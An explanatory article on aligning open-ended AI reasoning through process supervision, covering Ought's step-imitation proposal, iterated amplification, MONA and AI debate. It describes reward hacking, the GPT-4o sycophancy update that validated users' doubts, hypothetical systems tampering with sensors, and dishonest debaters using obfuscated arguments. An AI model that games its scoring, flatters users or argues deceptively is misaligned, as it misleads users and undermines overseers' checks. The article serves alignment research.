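# Learning human reasoning steps as a route to aligning open-ended AI reasoning

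## What is open-ended reasoning, and why is it hard to supervise?

Open-ended reasoning is reasoning about questions whose answers nobody can check easily, soon, or at all, such as whether a particular person should take iron supplements. Developers often improve AI systems by scoring their answers. This works well when the scorer can tell right answers from wrong ones, but much less well on open-ended questions. In 2018 Ought, a research non-profit, proposed training a system to imitate the small steps people take when they reason, so that trust in an answer can be based on how the system reached it.

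The iron question has no answer key, because the answer depends on who is asking, and for some people official bodies disagree. For someone who is pregnant and not anaemic, the World Health Organization advises iron, as it does for all pregnant women, whatever their iron status. Guidelines in the UK, the US and Australia either advise against giving it to everyone or do not address the matter, according to *The benefits and harms of oral iron supplementation in non-anaemic pregnant women* (Watt, Eaton and colleagues, 2025). For someone with haemochromatosis, an inherited condition in which iron builds up to toxic levels, the answer is no, according to the NIH Office of Dietary Supplements' *Iron Fact Sheet for Consumers*.

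Developers could train a system to answer such questions by adjusting it towards answers that users rate thumbs-up rather than thumbs-down. Users can tell whether an answer was clear and friendly, but they mostly cannot tell whether it was right, because someone who takes the tablets and feels better a month later does not know how she would have felt without them.

A different system might follow a written procedure for reviewing the literature, like the one Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun sketched in Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022). The reviewer first clarifies what kind of iron the question is about, what benefit the person hopes for, and how she will decide. The reviewer then searches for candidate papers and checks whether the people in each study resemble the person asking, whether it is a randomised trial or a pooled analysis of trials, and whether its risk of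 bias is tolerable. The reviewer discards studies that fail these checks and combines the rest into an answer. If no studies pass, the reviewer loosens the question and searches again. Stuhlmüller and Byun admit that this is "far from a great process", but a reader can inspect every stage.

A good procedure lets people check how a conclusion was reached even when there is no answer key, as the review by Watt and colleagues illustrates. They screened 3,723 articles and included 23 studies, 21 of them randomised trials. They rated two of those trials at low risk of bias, 13 as raising some concerns and six at high risk, and they gave reasons. For instance, several trials had left out women whose haemoglobin fell too far, which made iron look less useful than it was. A reader who distrusts the conclusion can dispute those judgements. The conclusion is still only part of an answer. Anaemia developed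 in 10.8% of the women who took iron and 20.4% of those who did not, birth weight and preterm births did not differ, and the evidence on harms was too poor to settle anything. Somebody still has to weigh these findings for each woman.

### Why nobody can check the answer

Some tasks have results that are easy to check. Ought's *Delegating open-ended cognitive work*, the written version of a 2019 talk, contrasts winning a game of Go with designing a great board game, and persuading Bob to buy a book with finding a book that will help him. Anyone can count territory on a Go board or see whether Bob bought the book. A large part of designing a great board game is working out what "great" means.

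In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei argues that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He lists five properties that make a task easy to verify: everyone agrees on what a good solution is, checking takes seconds, many solutions can be checked at once, the result of the check closely matches the solution's real quality, and the check can rank solutions as better or worse. His example of something very hard to verify is a made-up diet of bison and broccoli, which takes a moment to propose and years to test. Preparation can sometimes make checking easy, as an answer key does for a competition math problem and a good set of tests does for a piece of code.

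Open-ended questions resist checking for different reasons, and it helps to keep them apart because they call for different remedies.

Sometimes the result that would test a prediction comes too late. Between 1994 and 1998 the US housing department ran an experiment with 4,604 families living in high-poverty housing projects in five cities. It offered some of them, chosen at random, vouchers to move to better-off neighbourhoods. Data up to 2008, with children of all ages taken together, showed no sign that this raised the children's later incomes. *The Effects of Exposure to Better Neighborhoods on Children* (Chetty, Hendren and Katz, 2016) used tax records up to 2012, by which time more of the younger children had grown up. Children whose families had used a voucher to move to a low-poverty area before they turned 13 had incomes 31% higher in their mid-twenties than the comparison group.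 For children who moved as teenagers the effect was, if anything, slightly negative. A forecaster who predicted the gain in 1998 would have been scored badly in 2008, and correcting that score required both more years of data and the idea of splitting the children by age.

In other cases the result could arrive within months, but getting it costs too much. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, recruited 43 researchers to each carry out one idea written by either a human expert or a 2024 language model. The work took an average of 103 hours per idea. At the rates they paid, wages come to roughly $2,700 per idea, before computing costs and reviewers' fees. Training by trial and error can require many thousands of scored attempts, so scoring research ideas this way is impractical.

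It is easier to have experts read an idea and guess how well it will work, but the same study gives a reason to distrust those guesses. Before anyone carried out the projects, reviewers rated the likely effectiveness of the model's ideas at 6.0 out of 10 and that of the human ideas at 4.8. Afterwards, the model's ideas scored 4.1 and the human ideas still scored 4.8, a difference too small to rank the two groups with so few projects. For most measures, an idea's score before the work correlated only weakly with its score after. A developer who had used the first set of scores as a training signal would have trained a model to write ideas that read well, whether or not they worked.

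Experts sometimes disagree about what a good answer is. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to rate research proposals. Before discussion, the researchers' preferences between proposals agreed an estimated 53% of the time. Discussing disagreements and keeping only strongly held judgements raised this to 68%, and also requiring a gap of at least two points on a five-point scale raised it to 77%. Some disagreements had mundane causes, such as a misread proposal, but others were about whether a technique would work at all. The 92 pairs that survived the filtering make a usable test, on which the best model matched the experts' choices 60% of the time. But the filtering selected the pairs on which experts come closest to agreeing. Closer calls are surely common in research, and they have no agreed label to train on.

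The iron question has all three problems to some degree. Benefits and harms appear over months, a trial matched to one woman's circumstances would cost far more than the answer is worth to her, and the guideline writers disagree.

### How language models learn

A language model is a mathematical function, with billions of adjustable numbers, that predicts how a text continues. Developers first train it on an enormous collection of writing. It then produces an answer by predicting one small piece of text at a time, based on the text so far. At this stage it can continue almost any text, but it has no particular tendency to be helpful or correct.

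Further training shapes it, mainly through imitation learning and reinforcement learning. In imitation learning, developers collect examples from someone who can do the task and adjust the model to make it more likely to do the same in the same situation. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the examples for ChatGPT are ideal responses written by people or earlier models. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts, and developers score each one and adjust the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The score is called a reward. Because this method requires only a way to score attempts, not someone who can do the task, the model can become better at the task than its teachers, but what it learns depends heavily on how its attempts are scored.

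Many current models write at length before they answer, trying out approaches and correcting themselves. This text, called the chain of thought, resembles human working. The resemblance does not prove that the model reached its answer that way, although people often read the text as a record of the model's reasoning.

Reward hacking is getting a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task. In a standard example, a model learns to pass a programming test by writing code that works only on the test's inputs. On open-ended questions, the flaw is usually in the judge, because people reward answers they like or find convincing, and those answers may not be good.

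Something similar happened on April 25, 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. Among other changes, the developers had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Because several things changed at once, the episode doesn't show how much the clicks contributed. OpenAI's checks before launch also failed to prevent the problem. Its standard tests looked good, and so did a trial with a small number of users, but that trial relied on users' reactions, much as the new reward did. A few expert testers had said that the model felt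 slightly off, and the company launched it anyway.

### From outcomes to process

Outcome supervision trains a model only on judgements of its final answer or result. Process supervision trains it on judgements or demonstrations of individual reasoning steps. A reasoning step is one small piece of thinking that someone can read and judge on its own, such as asking a sub-question or drawing one inference. The word "outcome" is slightly misleading, because a thumbs-up on the iron answer counts as outcome supervision even though nobody has observed what the iron did.

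Stuhlmüller and Byun describe a spectrum from supervising outcomes to supervising process, and one of their examples is a question-answering system. At the outcome end, developers train a single neural network to turn questions into answers, and training favours whatever intermediate steps produce good scores. At the process end, they train one network to turn the question into search queries, another to pick relevant extracts from the search results, and another to condense a long answer into a short one. Each network learns from people's demonstrations of its task or their feedback on it. In the middle, developers keep the separate networks, but the system learns to search in whatever way leads to highly rated final answers instead of imitating the queries people write.

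In the iron example, that middle position could mean that the search part learns to find articles that lead to reassuring answers. The extracts would still be accurate and the summary would still match them, so the poor choice of evidence could be easy to miss.

A system's place on the spectrum depends on the signal each part learns from, not on whether the parts have sensible names. Ought's example is MuZero, which reached expert level at Go and chess and contains a component that looks like a model of the game. The developers trained all the components together to win, so this "model of the game" need not describe the game in terms a person would recognise.

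People often judge a conclusion by the process that produced it. Archaeologists cannot watch anyone make the first stone tools, but they accept a date for them because they can follow the reasoning, from the layer in which a tool lay to the magnetic traces in that layer's minerals. This is harder when the person judging knows less than the expert, which is the usual reason for consulting one. In Ought's example, someone choosing between glasses and laser eye surgery hears one expert say that the risks outweigh the benefits and another say that the operation pays for itself within ten years. She cannot tell who is right, and she might not be able to follow a full account of either expert's reasoning. But if she asks them which considerations come up in the ten most relevant Reddit posts, she can read the posts and see who summarised them better. Breaking reasoning into small steps may therefore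 let a person judge the steps even when she cannot judge the whole.

Developers have a steady incentive to train all of a system's parts together. Stuhlmüller and Byun concede that doing this can almost always improve the system on any single measure, though the parts then no longer make sense alone. They also concede that in computer vision and language processing, systems trained this way replaced more structured ones and did much better.

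### The proposal

The 2018 proposal lies near the process end. People work on hard questions in small recorded steps, and a model learns to predict the step that a person took in the same situation. This is called step imitation. Many predicted steps are then chained together to answer a question that no single step could settle, and the chain can be longer than any one person would have time for. No one has to score the final answer. The hope for safety is that any bad result would have to come from a sequence of steps that people endorse. Stuhlmüller, presenting the idea for Ought, called this "far from a guarantee" but a much better starting point than training on results alone.

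Whether AI can be aligned by learning human reasoning steps depends on several conditions. People must be able to write down how they reason, including what they normally do by intuition, and Stuhlmüller expected that making thinking explicit would change it. Difficult problems must divide into parts that make sense separately. He was unsure whether this holds for cases such as an exercise halfway through a mathematics textbook, which a reader solves with concepts built up over the earlier chapters. A model that learns from steps must be about as capable as one that learns from results, or few developers will choose it. The steps it writes must be the ones that produce its answer. And a long series of steps that each look fine to the person checking them must not lead to an outcome that nobody would have approved.

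## How would a system be trained on human reasoning steps?

Before a model can imitate reasoning steps, people have to write them down in a form it can learn from. People mostly think in silence, and a finished argument leaves out the dead ends and most of the choices about what to look into next. Stuhlmüller's 2018 proposal therefore begins with a way of working that leaves a usable record. A model can then be trained to imitate people's steps or only the answers those steps lead to, a distinction Stuhlmüller later admitted his talk had not made clear.

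### The workspace

In the proposal, a person works on one question in a workspace, which is roughly a page on a screen. She can make notes on a scratchpad, ask a sub-question, or reply to the question. Each sub-question opens a new workspace, where somebody else works in the same way. The workspaces form a tree with the original question at its root. Every workspace has a budget, and the person using it decides how much of it to give each sub-question, so the tree cannot grow forever.

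Each person in the tree sees only her own question and the answers that come back to her, and she works for only a short time, such as 15 minutes. Someone who spends a week on a problem builds up an understanding of it that her notes would never fully capture. If nobody spends more than 15 minutes, any understanding that passes from one part of the work to another has to be written down. Some thinking within the 15 minutes still goes unrecorded, but it cannot accumulate from one person's work to the next. According to Ought's *Factored Cognition*, recording explicit actions in narrow contexts like these was the only concrete way the organisation knew to turn thinking into training data.

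Stuhlmüller later gave another reason for withholding the wider context from each step. Whoever takes the next step has only the written reasoning to work from, which helps ensure that the reasoning is complete and that it actually causes the conclusion.

Many questions depend on more text than fits in a short message. A question about why a novel's hero crashed the car, for example, may depend on the whole novel. The proposal therefore lets people pass pointers, which are links to a document, a list or another message that the recipient opens only as far as she needs to. A person might receive a pointer to a list of studies and an instruction to apply to each of them. She could open a workspace for the first study and pass the rest of the list to someone else without needing to know what the studies are about.

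Work like this resembles a computer program more than a conversation, and in principle people in workspaces could carry out any algorithm. It is a much harder question whether they could also come up with the right algorithm while working 15 minutes at a time, and that is the question of whether decomposition works. But the design does not rely on the first person having a good plan. She can ask "What approach should we take to this problem?", receive a pointer to an approach, and then ask for the result of following it. With a large budget, the search for an approach can itself use a large tree of workspaces.

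In the proposal's training setup, a context is a frozen snapshot of one workspace, containing the question, the notes and the answers received so far. An action is the next thing the person does, and the human policy maps contexts to actions. The policy has no memory, so two people with the same snapshot count as being in the same situation. The proposal also treats all people as interchangeable, which Stuhlmüller called obviously false but convenient. The model only has to learn the human policy, because ordinary software handles everything else. When someone asks a sub-question, for instance, the software adds a reference to it in her workspace and creates a fresh workspace for whoever will answer it.

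### Pineapples in Denmark

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes much the same idea under the heading of imitating expert reasoning. Its example is the question of how many pineapples there are in Denmark. An expert could make a Fermi estimate, a rough calculation from quantities that are easier to guess. She asks how many people live in Denmark, how many pineapples the average Dane eats per year, and how long pineapples are stored. Multiplying the three answers, with storage time in years, gives a rough count of the pineapples in the country at any moment.

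Leike and colleagues give the sub-questions but no numbers. Suppose, for illustration, that the answers are 6 million people, one pineapple each per year, and two weeks. The estimate would then be 6,000,000 × 1 × 2/52, or about 230,000 pineapples. If people did this in Stuhlmüller's workspaces, they would produce eight pairs of context and action.

| Workspace | Context | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | "How many pineapples are there in Denmark?" | Ask "What is the population of Denmark?" |
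| Main question | The same, plus the answer "6 million" | Ask "How many pineapples does the average Dane consume per year?" |
| Main question | The same, plus the answer "1" | Ask "How long are pineapples stored?" |
| Main question | The same, plus the answer "2 weeks" | Note on the scratchpad "6 million × 1 × 2/52 ≈ 230,000" |
| Main question | The same, plus the note | Reply "About 230,000" |
| Population | "What is the population of Denmark?" | Reply "6 million" |
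| Consumption | "How many pineapples does the average Dane consume per year?" | Reply "1" |
| Storage | "How long are pineapples stored?" | Reply "2 weeks" |

A developer who kept only the final answer would get one training example from this work, the question paired with "About 230,000", which is little help with a question about mangoes in Norway. Several of the eight pairs are more useful, because asking for the population and multiplying a yearly rate by a storage time are also sensible steps for estimating mangoes. The recorded steps also make the estimate easier to correct, since a reader who thinks Danes eat three pineapples a year can change one line and triple the result.

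The last line of the table suggests a drawback of isolation. The person answering that sub-question does not know that it is part of an estimate of the number of pineapples in a country. "Stored" could mean the time in a warehouse or the whole time from the port to the kitchen, and if she picks the warehouse, the estimate comes out too low. A longer sub-question would prevent this, but only if the person asking it foresees the misunderstanding.

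### Four training objectives

An objective is the quantity that training pushes down or up. A developer with a set of questions and some people to help could choose among these four:

- Answer imitation: minimise −log p(A | Q)
- Step imitation: minimise −Σₜ log π(aₜ | cₜ)
- Outcome reward: maximise E[R(Q, A)]
- Step approval: at each step t, maximise E[v(cₜ, aₜ)]

In answer imitation, Q is a question, A is a person's answer to it, and p(A | Q) is the probability that the model gives that answer. The minus sign and the logarithm turn this probability into a penalty, which is zero if the probability is 1, 0.69 if it is one half, and 4.6 if it is one in a hundred.

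Step imitation applies the same penalty to every recorded step. Here cₜ is the context at step t, aₜ is the action the person took there, π(aₜ | cₜ) is the probability that the model takes the same action in the same context, and Σₜ is the sum over all steps. The pineapple estimate contributes one penalty to answer imitation and eight to step imitation.

*Chain of Thought Imitation with Procedure Cloning* (Yang, Abbeel and colleagues, 2022) compared these two kinds of imitation. In one test, an expert solved a maze with a standard search procedure, spreading out from the starting point until it reached the goal, then tracing the path back to find the best first move. One model learned only which move the expert made, while another learned to reproduce each stage of the search before making the move. The second model always succeeded on mazes with new layouts, while the first never did. The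 gain was much smaller in a simulated robot task, where imitating the steps reached 83.9%, compared with 78.2% for the best earlier method.

These results make it plausible that steps contain information that answers don't. But the expert was a computer program, and the recorded steps were the calculations that produced its move. Yang and colleagues suggest that one could also ask a human demonstrator to explain her thinking, but her explanation might leave out what actually determined her decision.

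The other two objectives are forms of reinforcement learning, and E stands for the average over the model's own attempts. In the outcome reward formula, A is now the model's own answer, R(Q, A) is that answer's score, and no term represents the steps.

In step approval, aₜ is the model's own step and v(cₜ, aₜ) is an overseer's judgement of how good that step is, including how useful it is likely to be later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, work out the difference from ordinary reinforcement learning. Ordinarily, training favours the action that maximises

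rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

where rₜ is the reward for the present step, the later terms are the rewards expected afterwards, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. Farquhar and colleagues set γ to zero, so that only the present step's reward counts. On its own this would tend to produce a short-sighted model. They therefore add the overseer's forecast of the step's later usefulness to the present reward. The model can still learn to plan ahead, but it learns the plans that make sense to the overseer.

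For this to work, the overseer must judge each step before seeing how it turns out. Suppose that whoever scores the final pineapple estimate prefers large numbers. Outcome reward would then favour any sub-question that tends to lead to large numbers, such as one that implicitly includes tinned pineapple, even if nobody noticed the connection. An overseer who rates the sub-question in advance hasn't seen the estimate, so its size can't sway her. If she waited for the estimate, her preference for large numbers could influence training again. She can still put as much effort as she likes into predicting how useful the sub-question will be. Farquhar and colleagues mention prediction markets and entire research projects as possible sources of approval.

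Step approval requires less skill from people than step imitation does. Leike and colleagues point out that someone who can't do a backflip could still teach an agent to do one by rewarding individual movements. She does have to know which movements help, whereas under outcome reward the training process would find them. Step approval also limits performance. In 2016 AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that top players first took for a blunder and later judged brilliant. An overseer rating that move in advance would probably have rated it poorly. Farquhar and colleagues accept that their method would miss good strategies of this kind along with harmful ones, and they do not recommend it for present systems, where they think the risks are still limited.

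### Handing the steps to a model

Stuhlmüller proposed starting with people in every workspace and gradually replacing them. In the first stage, the software repeats the recorded action whenever it meets a context that someone has already handled, which requires no machine learning. This saves more work than one might expect, because large trees contain many routine moves, such as checking whether a list is empty and taking its first item.

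The second stage is step imitation proper, where a model predicts what a person would do in a context nobody has seen before. In 2018 no model could do this for questions in general, so the proposal lets the model abstain and hand the context to a person. The model has to judge very reliably when to abstain, because errors accumulate along a chain. If each step is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, a chain of 100 steps is free of errors only 37% of the time.

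Ought studied this stage with the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), then a research centre at Oxford. People answered Fermi questions, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg, and judged whether politicians' statements were true. FHI says people do better on both tasks with more time to think and look things up. The researchers tried to predict individual people's judgements with a range of methods. Stuhlmüller reported in the talk that they had so far found it hard to make any non-trivial predictions.

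Language models have since made this stage practical. Ought later built Elicit, a research assistant that uses language models to answer questions from the scientific literature in separate steps. Stuhlmüller wrote that training on human examples had reduced misrepresentations to about 10%, which he called "obviously still unacceptable".

Even a perfect imitator would only take the steps that people take. Leike and colleagues suggest that developers could go further by running many copies of the model at once or running it faster, by finding and resolving inconsistencies in the expert's reasoning, or by training a new model to predict answers without working through the sub-questions. But they warn that imitating experts may still not be economically competitive with the method they favour, in which people only judge results, with help from AI assistants. Whether it is competitive depends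 on how good the experts' reasoning is and whether judging a result is easier than producing it.

### Trees too large to run

The third stage of Stuhlmüller's plan uses the last of those improvements because of the size of the trees. Ought explains the idea with a thought experiment. If you had 15 minutes to answer a question about a field of physics you had never heard of, you would probably fail. You could do much more if, during those 15 minutes, you could hand up to 100 tasks to copies of yourself. Each copy would have 15 minutes of its own but work so fast that its answer arrived at once. Ought calls this a one-step amplification. In the next round, each copy gets 100 copies to help it, and so on.

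The number of agents grows quickly even if each has only two helpers. One round of amplification gives a tree of three agents, two rounds give seven, and n rounds give 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1, so the tree grows roughly as 2ⁿ. After 30 rounds it has about 2.1 billion agents.

Automating most of the work does not help enough. If each agent takes one action and a model handles 90% of the actions, people still have about 215 million actions to take after 30 rounds. At five minutes each, these would take one person about 2,000 years without a break. Automating 90% of the actions divides the human work by ten, but each further round doubles it, so four more rounds cancel that reduction.

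The pineapple question does not need a tree this large, but Stuhlmüller had in mind questions that go beyond what the people involved know. For example, people can tell whether two sentences contradict each other by reading them, but not if the sentences are in a language none of them speak. They would then have to break the understanding of language into a vast number of small operations, such as working out what each pair of phrases could mean together. He accepted that such procedures could take an absurd amount of work, as long as they were correct, because he did not intend anyone to run them in full.

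Ought's *Predicting Slow Judgments* uses "distillation" to mean training fast systems to predict increasingly amplified human judgements. Developers start with the small tree from a single round of amplification and train a model to give the same answers directly, without asking sub-questions. They then build another small tree, using the new model as the helpers. This tree still has only three agents, but each helper now stands in for the whole of the previous tree. Repeating this process is usually called *iterated amplification*.

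*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) defines Amp(M) as a human answering a question with access to a model M. In the simplest version, training repeatedly adjusts M to imitate Amp(M). As M improves, so does Amp(M), which gives M a slightly better target to imitate.

*Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller, 2019) illustrates the process with multiplication. People supply the answers to the easiest problems, such as multiplying single digits or multiplying by 10, and show how to split harder problems into easier ones. To find 384 × 19, for instance, the model can add 300 × 19 and 84 × 19, each of which it can split further. Splitting all the way down to the easiest problems would take many calls to the model. But if an earlier round has trained the model to answer 300 × 19 and 84 × 19 directly, it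 only needs to add 5,700 and 1,596. It then trains on the result, 7,296, so that in later rounds it can answer 384 × 19 directly.

Evans and colleagues acknowledge that this training can fail. The model trains on its own answers, so it learns under worse conditions than a model with an answer key. Even with the right answers to copy, a small neural network cannot learn to multiply large numbers in a single pass, and no model can always compress an exponentially large tree into one pass. They hope that approximation will be enough, and cite AlphaZero, DeepMind's system for board games. AlphaZero compresses a search through an enormous number of possible games into a network that judges a position in one pass. The network does not play perfectly, but it plays impressively by human standards. In chess and Go, though, the rules determine who won, while this model has only its own answers to learn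 from. Stuhlmüller expected that distillation would almost certainly fail in some subjects, even with much better machine learning than existed in 2018.

### An experiment without people

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) built a working version of such a system in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*. Its three parts are an expert, H, who splits up questions; a model, X, which learns to answer them; and a second model, H′, which learns to imitate the expert so the expert has less to do. The system runs four processes at the same time.

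1. H takes a question and asks a sub-question, which X answers. After a fixed number of these exchanges, H gives a final answer, and the system stores the transcript.
2. H′ trains on the transcripts to predict H's sub-questions and final answers.
3. H′ takes H's place and works through many more questions with X, and the system stores each question with its final answer.
4. X trains on those questions and answers.

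Training uses two of the four objectives here, with H′ learning by step imitation and X by answer imitation. At first X's answers are random and useless. But H can answer the easiest questions without help, and X learns to imitate those answers. H can then use X to answer slightly harder questions, and the process repeats.

Christiano and colleagues tried this on five kinds of puzzle. In one, X receives a rule for shuffling 64 items and has to determine where a given item ends up after many shuffles. To find its position after 20 shuffles, H asks where it is after 10, and then where an item in that position would be after 10 more. The other puzzles included finding the shortest route through a network and working out a variable's value from a long list of definitions.

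X learned all five puzzles almost as quickly as a model trained on correct answers, though it used about twice as much computation per question. The model trained on correct answers needed tens of millions of examples, while H had to demonstrate between 6,000 and 24,000 decompositions, depending on the puzzle. The smaller number is encouraging if H is a person, because human demonstrations cost money.

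In the experiment, though, H was a short computer program that the researchers had written for each puzzle. They say their results don't show whether people can split up interesting real questions, or whether a model could learn the messy ways in which people would do it. Also, when H asked one of the simplest questions, such as where a single shuffle sends an item, the system looked up the correct answer instead of asking X. No such lookup is available for open-ended questions, such as how many pineapples a Dane eats.

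Christiano and colleagues also describe, but did not test, a more realistic case in which a person compares two designs for a city's transit system. Copies of X would estimate construction costs, look for groups of passengers whom one design serves badly, and forecast breakdowns. The person would then weigh their answers, which involves value judgements as well as facts, and X would learn both from the result. The division of labour need not be efficient, because X can learn from a person working with ten copies of X if together they do even slightly better than one copy alone.

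### Copying answers or copying steps

When training ends, only X remains. Christiano and colleagues write that the decomposition "is discarded as an artifact of training", and that X will generally not solve problems in the way H did. They count this as an advantage, because dividing a problem into independent pieces is often a slow way to solve it, and X can find a better one. But this is hard to reconcile with the hope that people could trust an answer because they had endorsed every step towards it, since X has no steps for them to endorse.

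Stuhlmüller came to a similar view of his own talk, later writing that it "mixes up three related ideas". In the first, step approval, a model works in a space that people can read and takes steps that an expert would approve of. In the second, distillation, a large network learns to answer questions as a big tree of experts would. It copies the tree's answers and not its steps, because the tree is too large for anyone to write out. The third, transparency, is some way of looking inside the distilled network to check that it behaves as the tree would. He also thought that distillation would probably need reinforcement learning to be competitive. The tree would then score the model's answers instead of providing answers to copy, and the model could learn to exploit mistakes in the scoring.

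A commenter on the talk asked why anyone should decompose questions if the model only copies the answers. If the training data consists of questions and final answers, it makes no difference whether the answers came from a huge tree of 15-minute tasks or from a few experts thinking normally, and the experts would be much quicker. The commenter found the plan circular, because people write down small steps to avoid the risk of training on answers alone, but the tree of steps then grows so large that developers train on the answers alone anyway.

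The commenter is right about questions that experts can answer unaided, such as counting pineapples. For these, a model that copied the tree's answer would be no more trustworthy than one that copied an expert's. Decomposition is easier to justify when no expert can answer the question, because the tree may then be the only source of answers to copy. The commenter accepted this for tasks too difficult for one person. The experiment by Christiano and colleagues suggests that decomposition can also turn a modest number of demonstrations into a very large number of training answers. Even with these benefits, the distilled model lacks the tree's readable chain of steps, and somebody still has to check that its answers match what a careful process would have produced.

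Ought later switched from having people break down the task of answering a question to having them break down the task of judging an answer, which suits reinforcement learning. With Elicit, it went back to breaking down the answering, but kept the steps separate and avoided training the whole chain together on its final result. A reader can therefore inspect the input and output of any step, but the system has to run every step for every question, which rules out trees with billions of parts.

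## Would steps that people endorse lead to safe conclusions?

Readable steps let people catch mistakes such as a misquoted study. The 2018 proposal aimed at more than this. Its hope was that a system made of steps people endorse would stay safe even when it became much more capable than the people checking it. Stuhlmüller and Byun call this "safety by construction". The argument has three premises:

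1. The system acts only through reasoning steps that people endorse, so any harm would have to come from a sequence of such steps.
2. Nobody trains the system on a measure of final results, so there is no such measure for it to game.
3. On hard questions that people have not settled, the system is about as uncertain as they are.

Stuhlmüller claimed only that this would be a better starting point than training on results, and that it was "far from a guarantee" of good behaviour. Developers cannot write down an objective such as "avoid side effects we would dislike if we understood them", so they reward results that look good. Stuhlmüller and Byun expect that a capable enough system will eventually find it easier to tamper with sensors or corrupt institutions than to do what people wanted. In one of their examples, a system advises a business on trades, product launches and hiring. If developers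 train it on the company's returns, it learns whatever tends to raise returns. They could instead train it to imitate decisions that a supervisor, using AI tools to examine each one thoroughly, thinks are good before anyone carries them out.

### Sound steps and a wrong conclusion

A reviewer of iron studies might drop one trial because its participants were older than the person asking, another because the dose was unusual, and a third because many people left early. Each decision is defensible, so someone who checked them one at a time would approve them all. But if the dropped trials were the ones that found harm, and the reviewer kept favourable trials with similar faults, the summary will be misleading.

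An extra step that compares all the exclusions would catch this, provided somebody thinks of adding it. An argument is harder to deal with when experts know it is wrong but none of them can find the bad step. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes this problem, which arose in tests of debate, where two AI systems argue for different answers in front of a human judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explains that a model may reach an answer by a short calculation that only a model can follow, while a version that people can check may be far too long to write out. The judge therefore examines only a small part of the argument and relies on each debater to point out the weakest step in the other's case.

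Barnes and Christiano had people play all the roles, using physics problems too hard for the judges. They found remedies for some dishonest tactics. For example, when a debater made claims that were each correct but misleading together, the researchers let the opponent dispute whether the claims supported the answer. They found no remedy for what they call obfuscated arguments, in which a long argument contains a few flawed steps and neither debater knows where they are.

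A version of one of their examples uses a 617-digit number N that is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that N is not prime but does not reveal its factors. To argue that N is prime, a dishonest debater divides the numbers from 2 to √N into 1,000 ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor of N. If all 1,000 claims were true, N would be prime, but exactly one is false. The honest debater knows this but cannot say which one without making progress on factoring N, which is beyond both debaters. Even a judge who could fully check ten ranges would have only a 1% chance of finding the false claim.

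Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would work, because a judge could learn that factoring is much harder than testing whether a number is prime, and so would not expect anyone to find the flaw. Their general method is harder to spot. To defend a false claim F, a debater picks a statement A that has an even chance of being true, and asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false, and nobody knows which. The debater can split each claim again similarly, giving four claims, still with only one false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and each is 99.9% likely to be true.

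In the physics debates, the dishonest side chose sub-claims that sounded relevant. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, it was possible to build dishonest arguments this way for every physics question they had been studying. They saw no reliable way to distinguish these arguments from honest ones, which can also be long and depend on every step.

A tree of workspaces can have the same problem if it includes sub-questions that the model cannot answer. According to a reply below Barnes and Christiano's post, one cannot always tell such a tree from a good one without unpacking all of it.

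Step imitation gives a model less incentive than debate does to produce obfuscated arguments. The people who record the steps are normally trying to get the answer right, and a model trained to imitate them isn't rewarded for being persuasive. Obfuscated arguments could still arise by accident, since mathematicians have sometimes believed incorrect proofs for years. But training is much more likely to find them if it rewards a model for convincing someone, as debate does. Distillation might also reward this if it relies on reinforcement learning.

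Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust a long argument in two cases. Either it is small enough that they would find any flaw, or it is robust enough to be right unless many steps are wrong. Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions cannot be justified by either kind of argument.

### Debating without finding the flaw

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) changes the rules of debate so that the honest side can win without finding the flaw. One system, the prover, splits a claim into sub-claims. Another, the estimator, estimates the probability that each one is true. The prover can challenge one of these probabilities as too high or too low, and the debate continues with that sub-claim.

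In the example of the large number, the estimator can give each of the 1,000 claims a probability of 99.9%. The prover does not know where the factor is either, so it cannot pick out a probability that is badly wrong. If one treats the claims as independent, the chance that all 1,000 are true is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the judge has no good reason to accept that N is prime. The estimator's probabilities only need to be good enough that a prover with limited computing power cannot tell them from the truth, a property called computational indistinguishability.

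Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, under these rules, a dishonest prover cannot win by obfuscation against an estimator with comparable computing power. An honest prover can win, but only if its argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the sub-claims do not change the conclusion much.

This assumption excludes many good arguments. Suppose an honest prover has a correct proof with 1,000 steps, all of them necessary. If an estimator gives each step a 99.9% probability of being correct, the conclusion again gets only about 37%, and each estimate is so close to the truth that the prover gains little by challenging it. An average over 1,000 small studies, by contrast, would barely change if every estimate were slightly off. The method therefore protects people from false conclusions partly by rejecting some true ones. The method's proof also assumes idealised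 players and a judge who is right about the simplest questions. It does not show how many open-ended questions have stable arguments, or whether a model could find them.

### What happens between the steps

Even if the written steps are sound, a network may be doing something else while it produces them. Steven Byrnes raised this objection in *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision" / MONA* (2023). He imagines asking an AI to make cheaper lidar, the laser sensors that some cars use to measure distances. The AI alternates between thinking and printing a proposed step. The printed steps look like a process that people can follow, but each one is also the outcome of thinking that nobody sees, so calling the system process-based seemed to Byrnes "almost a shell game".

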